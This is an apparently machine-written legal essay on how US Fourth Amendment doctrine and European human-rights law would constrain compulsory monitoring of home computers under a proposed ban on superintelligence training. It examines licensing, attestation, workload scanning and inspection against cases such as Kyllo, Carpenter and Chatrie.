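# Constitutional and human-rights limits on compulsory monitoring of personal computers

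## What a superintelligence ban would require of private computers

Constitutional and human-rights law limits how closely a government may monitor what people do with their own computers. These limits affect proposals to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because a ban would probably work by controlling computing power, some of which is in private homes. No country requires home computers to report to the state on whether they are training AI. If one did, American courts would test the law mainly against the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and European courts would test it against the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

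Developers train a modern AI system by using specialised chips to carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which gradually adjust the system's internal numbers until it performs well. *Compute* is the usual word for both the amount of calculation and the hardware that performs it. Regulators favour compute as a target because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

### The draft agreement and its limits

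In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, published a full treaty text for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and research into better methods. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, open to revision in negotiation.

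The main limit is on the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Countries would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling, to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

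Nobody can see from outside how many operations a machine has performed, so the draft also limits hardware. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Any set of chips exceeding 16 H100-equivalents, whether in one building or networked to work together, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most allowed outside such a facility, would take 7.3 days running efficiently to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the prohibition begins.

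Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The website of the related book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests a tighter limit of "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s; nine would cost at least $270,000. Scher and colleagues accept that a limit of eight might prove necessary. Today's laptops, phones and games consoles are far below both limits. Scher and colleagues would also let the head of the coalition's technical body change the limit immediately if delay poses a security risk. To last longer than thirty days, the change would need the approval of a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

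### Why the limit might shrink

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute required has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. They conclude that, to keep the same assurance about what people can build, governments would have to cut the cluster size at which monitoring begins to a third each year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months.

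*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by the research group Epoch AI, gives a faster rate. It combined scores from 38 tests of AI ability into one scale and compared models' positions on that scale with the compute used to train them. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. The table applies both rates to the 16-chip limit.

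| Years elapsed | H100-equivalents, falling 3× a year | H100-equivalents, falling 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming card of 2025, has a nominal 16-bit speed of very roughly 0.2 to 0.4 H100-equivalents, depending on how one counts. By that measure, the limit would fall to the level of a single gaming card during the fourth year at the slower rate and during the third at the faster one. The card has much less memory than an H100, so it would train large models less well than its speed implies. But Scher and colleagues based their thresholds on the methods of mid-2025, so a year of the shrinkage may already have happened. Hardware is also improving. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so home computers would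 get closer to the limit even as it fell.

The table's figures are uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for their annual factor, so the limit might never change or might drop to a third of an H100 in a single year. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of training, which matters a good deal for home computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing innovations one at a time from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Earlier work had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, because the biggest advances, above all the transformer architecture behind today's language models, mostly improve efficiency in large training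 runs.

That is the best reason to think the table's pace is too fast for home hardware, but there is evidence the other way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period, and that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. A ban might also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that a lasting shortage of compute would push developers towards algorithms that make better use of small training runs. So it is very uncertain how fast compute requirements will fall at home scale, but much less uncertain that they will fall. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through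 compute would probably become infeasible.

### Restricting research instead of watching homes

To slow this trend, MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient to train, along with methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. These restrictions raise free-speech objections of their own. Scher and colleagues defend them partly because they consider the alternative worse. If efficiency gains continued, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. Even if someone could, it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They suggest that the restrictions might extend to research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if such hardware threatened verification. MIRI's plan therefore does not include monitoring home computers, but a government might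 resort to that if some of the banned research continued.

Some forbidden research could escape a ban because much AI research needs little equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware behind each. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that a cluster of that size is more than the average consumer owns but small enough to be "effectively undetectable". It would also fall below the draft's 16-chip limit, so a person could do forbidden research at home with a lawful quantity of hardware.

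Barnett's figures probably understate the computing power this research needs, because he could count only published experiments. That leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of confirming that an idea holds up in large models. The amount of hardware used for such research has also been roughly doubling each year, and on that trend the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Scher's list of 28 ways to police a research ban stays well short of general surveillance. It includes search warrants for suspects' computers and monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations and researchers.

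Some advocates of chip controls deny that homes need to be involved. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a different proposal called Plan A, under which chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them would register with governments and submit to inspection. An H100 costs about $40,000, the post argues, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Linking many small chips wastes most of their power, and the largest decentralised training run so far has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. The post concedes that if production of consumer hardware were heading for twice its current level, which at present growth would happen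 in the mid-2030s, governments might have to tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

Much of the disagreement is about how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous. Plan A's estimate is for a frontier model, and the largest training runs have now likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. MIRI's ceiling is a hundred times lower. If efficiency triples each year, it would close that gap in a little over four years, so Plan A's reassurance would hold for longer than the table above suggests, though not indefinitely. Even with redesigned chips, officials would need a way to know that an owner has not switched the restriction off.

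### Four measures a legislature might choose

A legislature that decided it had to regulate private computers could use mild or very intrusive measures. Four measures span this range, and judges would have to assess each separately.

*Owner licensing* requires anyone who holds more than a set quantity of AI chips to register, hold a licence and accept inspection. The licensing agency learns who the holder is, where the chips are, how many there are, and whatever its inspectors see during visits. Most households would have no contact with the agency. Scher and colleagues considered a similar measure, formal registration of all chips and sales above one H100-equivalent, but left it out of their draft because it was more than they needed.

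*Status attestation* would require every computer sold to send an agency a signed report of its identity, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware) and whether its compute limit is active. The compute limit, built into the chip, would count operations and stop AI training beyond a set amount. The agency would receive no files, messages or other content, but it could link a machine to a person if it also held sales records.

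Under *workload scanning*, software or firmware on every computer examines what the machine is running and reports suspected AI training. The scanner has to examine all of the owner's activity to recognise forbidden training. The agency sees only the reports, but some will be mistaken and will expose information about people who did nothing wrong.

*Compulsory inspection* allows officials to examine any private computer, in person or remotely, without suspecting its owner of anything. They could see anything stored on it, which for most people includes photographs, correspondence, and medical and financial records.

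Status attestation relies on a cryptographically signed statement, called an attestation, that a device makes about its own hardware and software. The manufacturer places a secret number, the private key, inside a chip in the device and keeps a matching public key on record. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the firmware. The agency sends a random number, and the chip uses its private key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together. The agency can then use the public key to check that the signature came from that chip, that the reply is not a recording of an old one, and that the fingerprint matches a firmware version on its approved list.

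Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine a way to verify the location of AI chips by timing their replies to servers around the world. They warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the replies, and they think existing chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. Physical inspection could start immediately, they note, but inspectors need access to the machines. That is a manageable request in a data centre, but inspecting computers kept at home would require entering people's homes.

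### Three bodies of law and their courts

Judicial review is the power of judges to test a law or an official act against a higher legal rule. If a law fails the test, the consequences depend on the court.

In the United States, the Constitution overrides statutes, and any court can refuse to apply a statute that violates it. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. A judge reviewing a monitoring requirement asks whether it is a search and, if so, whether it is reasonable. The Supreme Court's interpretation is final unless the Court later overrules it or the Constitution is amended.

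The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty among 46 countries, including every member of the European Union, the United Kingdom and Turkey. Its Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A state that interferes with any of these must show that its action had a basis in law, served a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. A person who has lost in the national courts can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot strike down a statute. If it finds a violation, international law requires the state to put the matter right.

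The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a narrower reach than the Convention but stronger remedies. It binds the EU's own institutions, and it binds the 27 member states when they implement EU law. It protects personal data as a separate right from private life, and it forbids any limit that destroys the essence of a right, whatever the public purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union can declare an EU regulation or directive invalid, and national judges must set aside domestic law that conflicts with the Charter. A French law implementing an EU scheme to monitor home computers could therefore be challenged under both the Charter and the Convention, while a British law could be challenged only under the Convention.

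## Deciding whether the monitoring is a search under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" and provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause". Effects are personal belongings, including home computers. If a monitoring law involves no search, officials need no warrant, suspicion or special justification under the Amendment. A law that does involve a search can still be upheld if the search is reasonable.

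Judges keep revising what counts as a search as technology changes. The latest major ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), about phone location records that police obtained from Google.

### When a company's search counts as the government's

Companies would do much of the monitoring that a law required. A chip maker would write the firmware, and an operating-system company or cloud provider might run the scan. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the Amendment did not apply to the employees' search, and that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen.

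A company acts as the government's agent when the government requires it to search. Federal rules required railways to test the blood and urine of crews after serious accidents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated those tests as government searches even though the railways carried them out.

For online companies, most of the law comes from prosecutions over child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires platforms that know of such images to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which acts as a clearing house. It does not require platforms to look for the images, but many do, by comparing each file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not a government agent when it did this.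 Google had a duty to report what it found, but no statute compelled it to search.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, applies these cases to cloud companies that rent out computing power for AI. The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company becomes a government agent, so the appeals courts use several. Three circuits ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask, among other things, whether the government compelled the search. Companies have easily avoided being treated as government agents. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook only had to state that it had an independent business reason for scanning.

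Lu concludes that a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would not have made cloud companies government agents, because they would have had to report certain large training runs by foreign customers if they knew of them, but would not have had to look for them. She argues that a company that began inspecting customers' data because of a new law would struggle to show a purely private purpose.

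Home computers are an easier case, since status attestation and workload scanning would run on every machine only because a statute required it, and attestation reports would go straight to an agency. A legislature could try to avoid the problem by requiring manufacturers to report only the illegal training they happened to discover. Manufacturers would then be free not to look, however, and the government would depend on enough of them choosing to.

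Officials would also have to be careful with whatever a company sent them, because examining more than the company did may be a new search. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had flagged one image attached to an email. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children opened the email and three other attachments, which nobody at AOL had seen. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by future Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that the Center was acting as the government and had examined more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit likewise found a new search when an officer opened files that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree, and the Sixth relied on the finding that Google's matching was reliable. A hash match is close to certain, but a program's classification of a workload as "AI training"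 is a guess, so even those two courts might treat an official's examination of a flagged computer as a new search.

### The property test and the privacy test

Monitoring by officials is a search under the Fourth Amendment if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether officials intruded on someone's property to gather information, as the Supreme Court held they had in *United States v. Jones* (2012) when investigators attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. The second is whether they intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, even if they touched nothing. This test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a microphone on the outside of a public phone booth. It requires that the person tried to keep something private and that society accepts the expectation of privacy as reasonable.

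The property test may produce different results for new computers and those people already own. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), drug agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether, which an informant sold to the suspects. The justices later explained in *Jones* that Karo could not object to the beeper's presence because he had accepted the can with the beeper already inside. Buying a computer with reporting firmware already installed is much the same, except that Karo could have bought his ether elsewhere, while a computer buyer would have no alternative. A compulsory update to a computer someone already owns looks more like the tracker in *Jones*, if courts accept that installing software can be a trespass.

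*Karo* also supports the owner's argument, because the Court held that monitoring the beeper while it was inside a private house was a search. The signal revealed that the can was in the house, which officers could not have seen from outside.

The Court went further in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents who suspected a man of growing marijuana under lamps pointed a thermal imager at his house from the street. The imager showed only that parts of the building were unusually warm. The Court called this a search and refused to ask whether the information was intimate, because it regards every detail of a home's interior as private. It had reasoned similarly in *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), holding that an officer who was lawfully in a flat carried out a search when he moved a turntable to read its serial number.

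In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court held that police need a warrant to search the contents of an arrested person's phone, although they may look through his bag without one. The Court reasoned that a phone holds much more about his life, and the same reasoning covers a laptop.

### Information that a company already holds

The government's position is stronger when a company holds the information. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to a business generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for it. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in an earlier, unrelated *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that both customers had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

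In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the rule to phone location records. Police investigating robberies had made wireless companies hand over records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people do not really choose to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it connects and modern life is hard to manage without one. The Court left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

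### *Chatrie v. United States*

That question arose again after a man stole $195,000 at gunpoint from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Security cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone beforehand, so police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google ran a service called Location History that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. It first gave police anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. Police picked nine of them and received two hours of their location data, including movements outside the 150-metre area. Police then narrowed the list to three users, and Google supplied their names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

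On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices held that the police had carried out a search. Elena Kagan wrote for herself, John Roberts, Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It logged a phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could show which floor of a building someone was on. Users also treated it as a personal journal that they could consult and edit.

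The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. Kagan rejected any exemption for short periods. She wrote that even a short log can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that where the Amendment applies, it applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" that officials obtain. The government also pointed out that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly pressed people to enable it and that nearly everything on a phone involves opting in to something. In her view, people do not share private information in the relevant sense "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

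Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would abandon the privacy test. He concluded that the records were Chatrie's "effects" because Google's terms called them the user's information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete them, and several states' laws treat computer data as property. He reasoned that people still own belongings they leave with someone else, and that the government searched Chatrie's when it compelled Google to look through them. He also wondered whether the majority meant to end the third-party doctrine quietly.

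Samuel Alito dissented, joined in part by Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location in return for a service, just as bank customers share their transactions with their bank. The data covered two hours and centred on a public place, and most people did without the feature. Alito also objected that the majority had given no usable test for when police need a warrant, leaving it unclear whether they now need one for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Barrett wrote separately that she did not dispute *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed.

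The Court sent the question of whether the search was reasonable back to the Fourth Circuit, which must determine whether the warrant was specific enough and rested on probable cause at each of its three steps. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, since police chose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. Even if Chatrie wins on these points, his conviction could stand, because courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. That rule would not prevent a computer owner from challenging a monitoring statute, because it concerns evidence at a trial and the owner would be asking a judge to block the monitoring itself.

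The Fourth Circuit had not ruled on the geofence warrant by late October 2026. It received a request on 1 September to hold the search unconstitutional (Quinlan, *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards*, 2026) and has since scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has also agreed to hear a geofence case (Lowrey, *Pa. Justices To Review Geofence Challenge Post-Chatrie*, 2026).

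Another Fourth Circuit decision is more relevant to status attestation. Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) describes how Baltimore police used a device that imitates a phone tower, which makes nearby phones transmit identifying signals so that officers can find a particular one. The court held in *Andrews v. Baltimore City Police Department*, on 24 September 2026, that this was a search. Status attestation would also make a device identify itself to the government, though its purpose would not be to find anyone.

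### Signals that reveal only illegality

The government's best reply comes from cases about drug-sniffing dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court stated that letting a trained dog sniff luggage at an airport is not a search, because the dog reveals only whether the luggage contains drugs. In *Jacobsen*, the Court said the same of a chemical test that showed whether the powder in the parcel was cocaine. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) extended the rule to a dog walked around a car during a lawful traffic stop. The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping contraband secret, so a technique that can reveal only contraband invades no legitimate privacy.

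A government lawyer could describe a compute report in the same terms, as a single yes-or-no bit from which the agency learns only whether the owner has broken the law. *Kyllo* does not defeat this argument, because the Court in *Caballes* distinguished *Kyllo* on the ground that a thermal imager can detect lawful activity, such as someone taking a sauna. Kagan's rejection of a minimum quantity of information is not enough for the owner either, because the dog cases depend on the kind of information a technique can reveal. Even a long report would pass their test if all of it concerned contraband.

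Much then depends on what the bit means. Suppose it reports that a machine has performed more than 10^22 operations, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty begins to require approval and monitoring. One top gaming card would need very roughly ten to nineteen months of continuous work to reach that total, based on figures from Scher and colleagues. Someone could reach it by rendering films or simulating proteins, without training any AI. Even AI training above that point would be lawful with approval. The bit would therefore show that someone had done a lot of computing, but the agency would have to investigate further to find out whether it was illegal.

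Colorado's Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty after the state legalised marijuana for adults. *People v. McKnight* (2019) involved a dog trained to alert to both marijuana and illegal drugs, whose alert did not show which it had smelled. The court held that the dog's sniff was a search because it could now reveal something lawful. The ruling rests on the state's constitution, so it does not bind courts applying the Fourth Amendment, but its reasoning applies well to a compute counter.

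The bit could instead report only that the owner has disabled a compulsory compute limit. If disabling it were always a crime, this would be much closer to the dog-sniff cases. A fault or a botched repair might produce the same signal, but dogs also make mistakes, and the Court in *Caballes* gave that little weight. The more serious objection is that a legislature could create the offence to justify the sensor. For example, it could ban heating a bedroom above a set temperature and require every thermostat to report violations, which would leave little of the protection in *Kyllo*. The government could answer that legislatures also decide which drugs are contraband, and that the Court has never treated this as a reason to forbid dog sniffs.

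Location also matters. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug dog onto a suspect's front porch, and the Court held 5–4 that this was a search. The majority relied on property rights, reasoning that the porch is part of the home and that visitors have no implied permission to bring a dog there to look for evidence. Kagan, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would also have found an invasion of privacy under *Kyllo*. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether officials conduct a search when, without trespassing, they pick up a signal from inside a home that reveals only illegality.

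### Cloud records and home computers after *Chatrie*

In a 2025 article, Lu sorts cloud customers' information into two kinds. Usage metrics, such as how much computing power a customer bought and when, are records the cloud company needs to run its business. She compares them to the telephone numbers in *Smith* and thinks the government could probably collect them without a search. She argues that encrypted content, including training data and models, remains protected because encrypting it is like locking it in an opaque container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr rejected this comparison in 2001, arguing that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, which the Amendment never protected. Lu cites the reply that an outsider can learn a language but cannot guess an encryption key.

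*Chatrie* strengthens Lu's argument about content and makes it depend less on encryption. Kagan gave emails, documents and photographs as examples of things users reasonably regard as their own even though a company stores them. A customer's private model seems to belong on that list. The ruling also weakens a counter-argument Lu took seriously, that customers agree to searches when they accept a company's terms of service. Some courts have accepted that argument in cases about child-abuse images. Kagan did not rule on contractual consent, but she gave little weight to the prompts through which users had switched on Location History.

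The Fourth Amendment status of usage metrics is less certain than it was. The Court did not overrule *Smith* or the 1976 *Miller* decision, and a monthly total of chip-hours still looks like an ordinary billing record. A minute-by-minute log of which programs a customer ran would reveal far more, and after *Chatrie* a court might well protect it. Alito's complaint about the missing line applies here, because it is unclear how detailed a log must be before courts stop treating it like the bank records in *Miller*.

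None of this reasoning transfers easily to a computer at home. The cloud company's metrics lose protection because the customer has already given them to a business. When someone trains a model on a home computer, no business necessarily has a record of it. A monitoring law would have to create that record and send it to the state, and the owner would not be sharing it voluntarily. Routing the report through the manufacturer would not change this, since the law would be forcing the manufacturer to collect it.

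Some operating systems already send usage data to their makers. A government that demanded this data would have a stronger argument under the third-party doctrine, but it would have to persuade a court that people share data more voluntarily by running a computer than by carrying a phone. Lu suggests that chips could report the amount of computing done without exposing the underlying data. On a home computer, this would reduce the intrusion, but the owner would still not have volunteered the information.

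### Applying the tests to the four measures

Under owner licensing, registration is probably not a search. The holder fills in a form stating how much specialised hardware they have, and the agency can check it against the dealer's sales records, which have little protection under *Smith* and *Miller*. The Court has accepted that compelled disclosure can be a search, so a form that also required the holder to state what they were computing would be more likely to count as one. An inspector who enters a house or a private office to count chips is searching it under both the property test and the privacy test.

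Status attestation is the hardest kind of monitoring to classify. In the government's favour, the report contains no files or messages, and several appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in an internet address. The government could also cite *New York v. Class* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that drivers have no such expectation in a car's identification number, because the law requires makers to put it where anyone outside can read it. But a serial number on a computer inside a house is not visible from outside, and the Court in *Class* treated an officer's reaching into the car to uncover the number as a search.

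The owner can argue that the monitoring is a search by citing *Hicks* on serial numbers, *Karo* and *Kyllo* on signals from inside a home, and *Andrews* on making a device identify itself. A federal appeals court has also treated readings from household smart meters as searches. If the computer reported at every start-up, the times alone would show when people were awake and at home. Gorsuch's approach also supports treating the monitoring as a search, perhaps more directly than it did in *Chatrie*, because the computer is plainly the owner's property and the government would be using it to look for violations.

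A court would therefore probably call status attestation a search. It might decide otherwise if the report were a single bit, sent anonymously once a year, that could reveal only that a limit had been disabled. But the agency could not trace such a report to a computer, so the report would be of little use for enforcement.

Workload scanning is almost certainly a search. The scanner would examine everything on the machine because the state had ordered it to, and Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* treats that kind of compelled rummaging as a search even before any official has seen the results. The five justices in Kagan's majority have also named emails, documents and photographs as things people may expect to keep from the government. The government could argue that nobody loses privacy while only software sees the files, and that the search begins when a report reaches an official. The dog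 cases give that argument some support, but most AI training on home computers would be lawful, and a scanner that mistook a permitted workload for a forbidden one would report on an innocent person.

Compulsory inspection of a computer is a search whether officials come to the door or connect remotely. After *Riley*, the government could not seriously claim that reading a computer's contents falls outside the Fourth Amendment, so it would have to argue that searching people it does not suspect of anything is reasonable.

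## Deciding whether monitoring without suspicion or a warrant is reasonable

Officials normally make a search reasonable under the Fourth Amendment by first persuading a judge that they have probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence in a particular place. None of the four measures could be justified this way, because all of them cover people whom nobody suspects.

The Supreme Court treats searches without a judge's approval as unreasonable unless they fit one of a few exceptions, and two of these might cover monitoring of private computers. An *administrative search* is an inspection to enforce a regulatory scheme, such as a housing code. The *special needs* doctrine permits some searches without suspicion when the government's main purpose is something other than ordinary crime control and warrants would be impractical. The doctrines overlap, and judges sometimes treat administrative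 searches as a type of special needs search.

### Housing inspections and area warrants

In 1963, Roland Camara was living on the ground floor of a San Francisco building, although the building's permit did not allow anyone to live on that floor. He refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to refuse, but it also made the warrant much easier to get. A city can get what lawyers call an area warrant by showing a judge that it has reasonable standards for inspecting a whole area, based on factors such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. It does not need evidence that a particular home breaks the housing code.

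The Court gave three reasons for relaxing the usual standard. The public and the courts had long accepted housing inspections. No other method would reliably find hazards such as faulty wiring, which nobody can see from the street. And the inspections were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime, so they invaded privacy only to a limited extent.

The second reason could also support a programme to check home computers, since a few chips running in a spare room are about as hard to see from outside as bad wiring. The other two reasons would support it less well, because no country has a tradition of inspecting home computers, and searching one reveals far more personal information than checking a fuse box. The purpose of the inspection also affects which warrant officials need. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), several justices explained that investigators can enter a burnt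 house with an administrative warrant to learn how the fire started, but need an ordinary criminal warrant if they mainly want evidence of arson.

### Closely regulated businesses

For some businesses, the Court doesn't even require an area warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars and asked for its licence and its register of vehicles. The owner, Joseph Burger, had neither, so the officers checked serial numbers and found stolen cars. State law allowed these inspections without a warrant, and the Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that people who enter a closely regulated trade know inspectors will come and so can expect less privacy.

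An inspection of such a business must still meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade. Inspections without warrants must be necessary for the regulations to work. And the law must protect owners as a warrant would, by giving them notice that they will be inspected and limiting when, where and what inspectors may search.

Los Angeles tried to use this exception for hotels. A city ordinance required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck the ordinance down by five votes to four. Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the owner of an ordinary business must have a chance of precompliance review, which means that a neutral decision-maker considers the owner's objection before any punishment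 for refusing. The procedure can be simple. An officer could serve a subpoena without showing probable cause, and an owner who objected could ask an administrative judge to cancel it. An officer who feared that the owner would falsify the records could guard them until the hearing.

Sotomayor also rejected the claim that hotels are closely regulated. The Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels need licences and must follow hygiene rules, but nothing about them is inherently dangerous, and she thought that if such rules were enough, the exception would cover most businesses. Antonin Scalia pointed out in dissent that lower courts had treated many other businesses as closely regulated, including pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers. A court could therefore add AI data centres without departing much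 from what other courts have done.

### Devices that report automatically

Status attestation would rely on a machine that reports automatically, rather than on inspectors who visit in person, as in *Burger*. Four federal appeals court rulings deal with devices of this kind. In the Seventh Circuit, truckers challenged electronic logs in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation* (2016), and householders challenged electricity meters in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Charter-boat owners challenged trackers in the Fifth Circuit's *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. Department of Commerce* (2023), as did lobstermen in the First Circuit's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025).

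| Device | What it records | How often | Whom it covers | Outcome and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck logs | Driver, driving time, mileage, engine status, approximate location | Hourly on the road, and whenever the driver goes on or off duty | Most long-distance commercial drivers | Lawful: a closely regulated trade, with a narrow log |
| Smart meters | A home's total electricity use | Every 15 minutes | Households buying power from the city | Lawful: the utility wanted to run the grid, not catch offenders |
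| Charter-boat trackers | Position | At least hourly, all year | More than 1,300 boats in the Gulf of Mexico | Unlawful: Congress had not authorised them |
| Lobster-boat trackers | Time and position | Every minute under way, every six hours in dock | Maine boats with federal permits | Lawful: a closely regulated trade, with narrow data |

The Seventh Circuit upheld the electronic truck logs without deciding whether they were a search. It decided that trucking is closely regulated by considering how long and how thoroughly the government has regulated it and how dangerous it is. Federal rules have limited drivers' hours since 1935, and drivers had to show inspectors paper logs long before electronic ones existed. The Transportation Department estimated that the electronic logs, which are harder to falsify, would save 26 lives and prevent 562 injuries a year. The data stayed with the driver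 and the trucking company until an official asked to see it, and officials could use it only to enforce the limits on hours. The Supreme Court declined to hear the truckers' appeal in June 2017 (Holland & Knight, 2017).

That history would not help a government that wanted reports from home computers. The court in *Owner-Operator* treated the electronic log as a better version of a record truckers already kept, and it noted that a history of unrelated regulation counts for less. Home computers must meet rules on radio interference and electrical safety, but their owners have never had to keep a record of what the machines compute.

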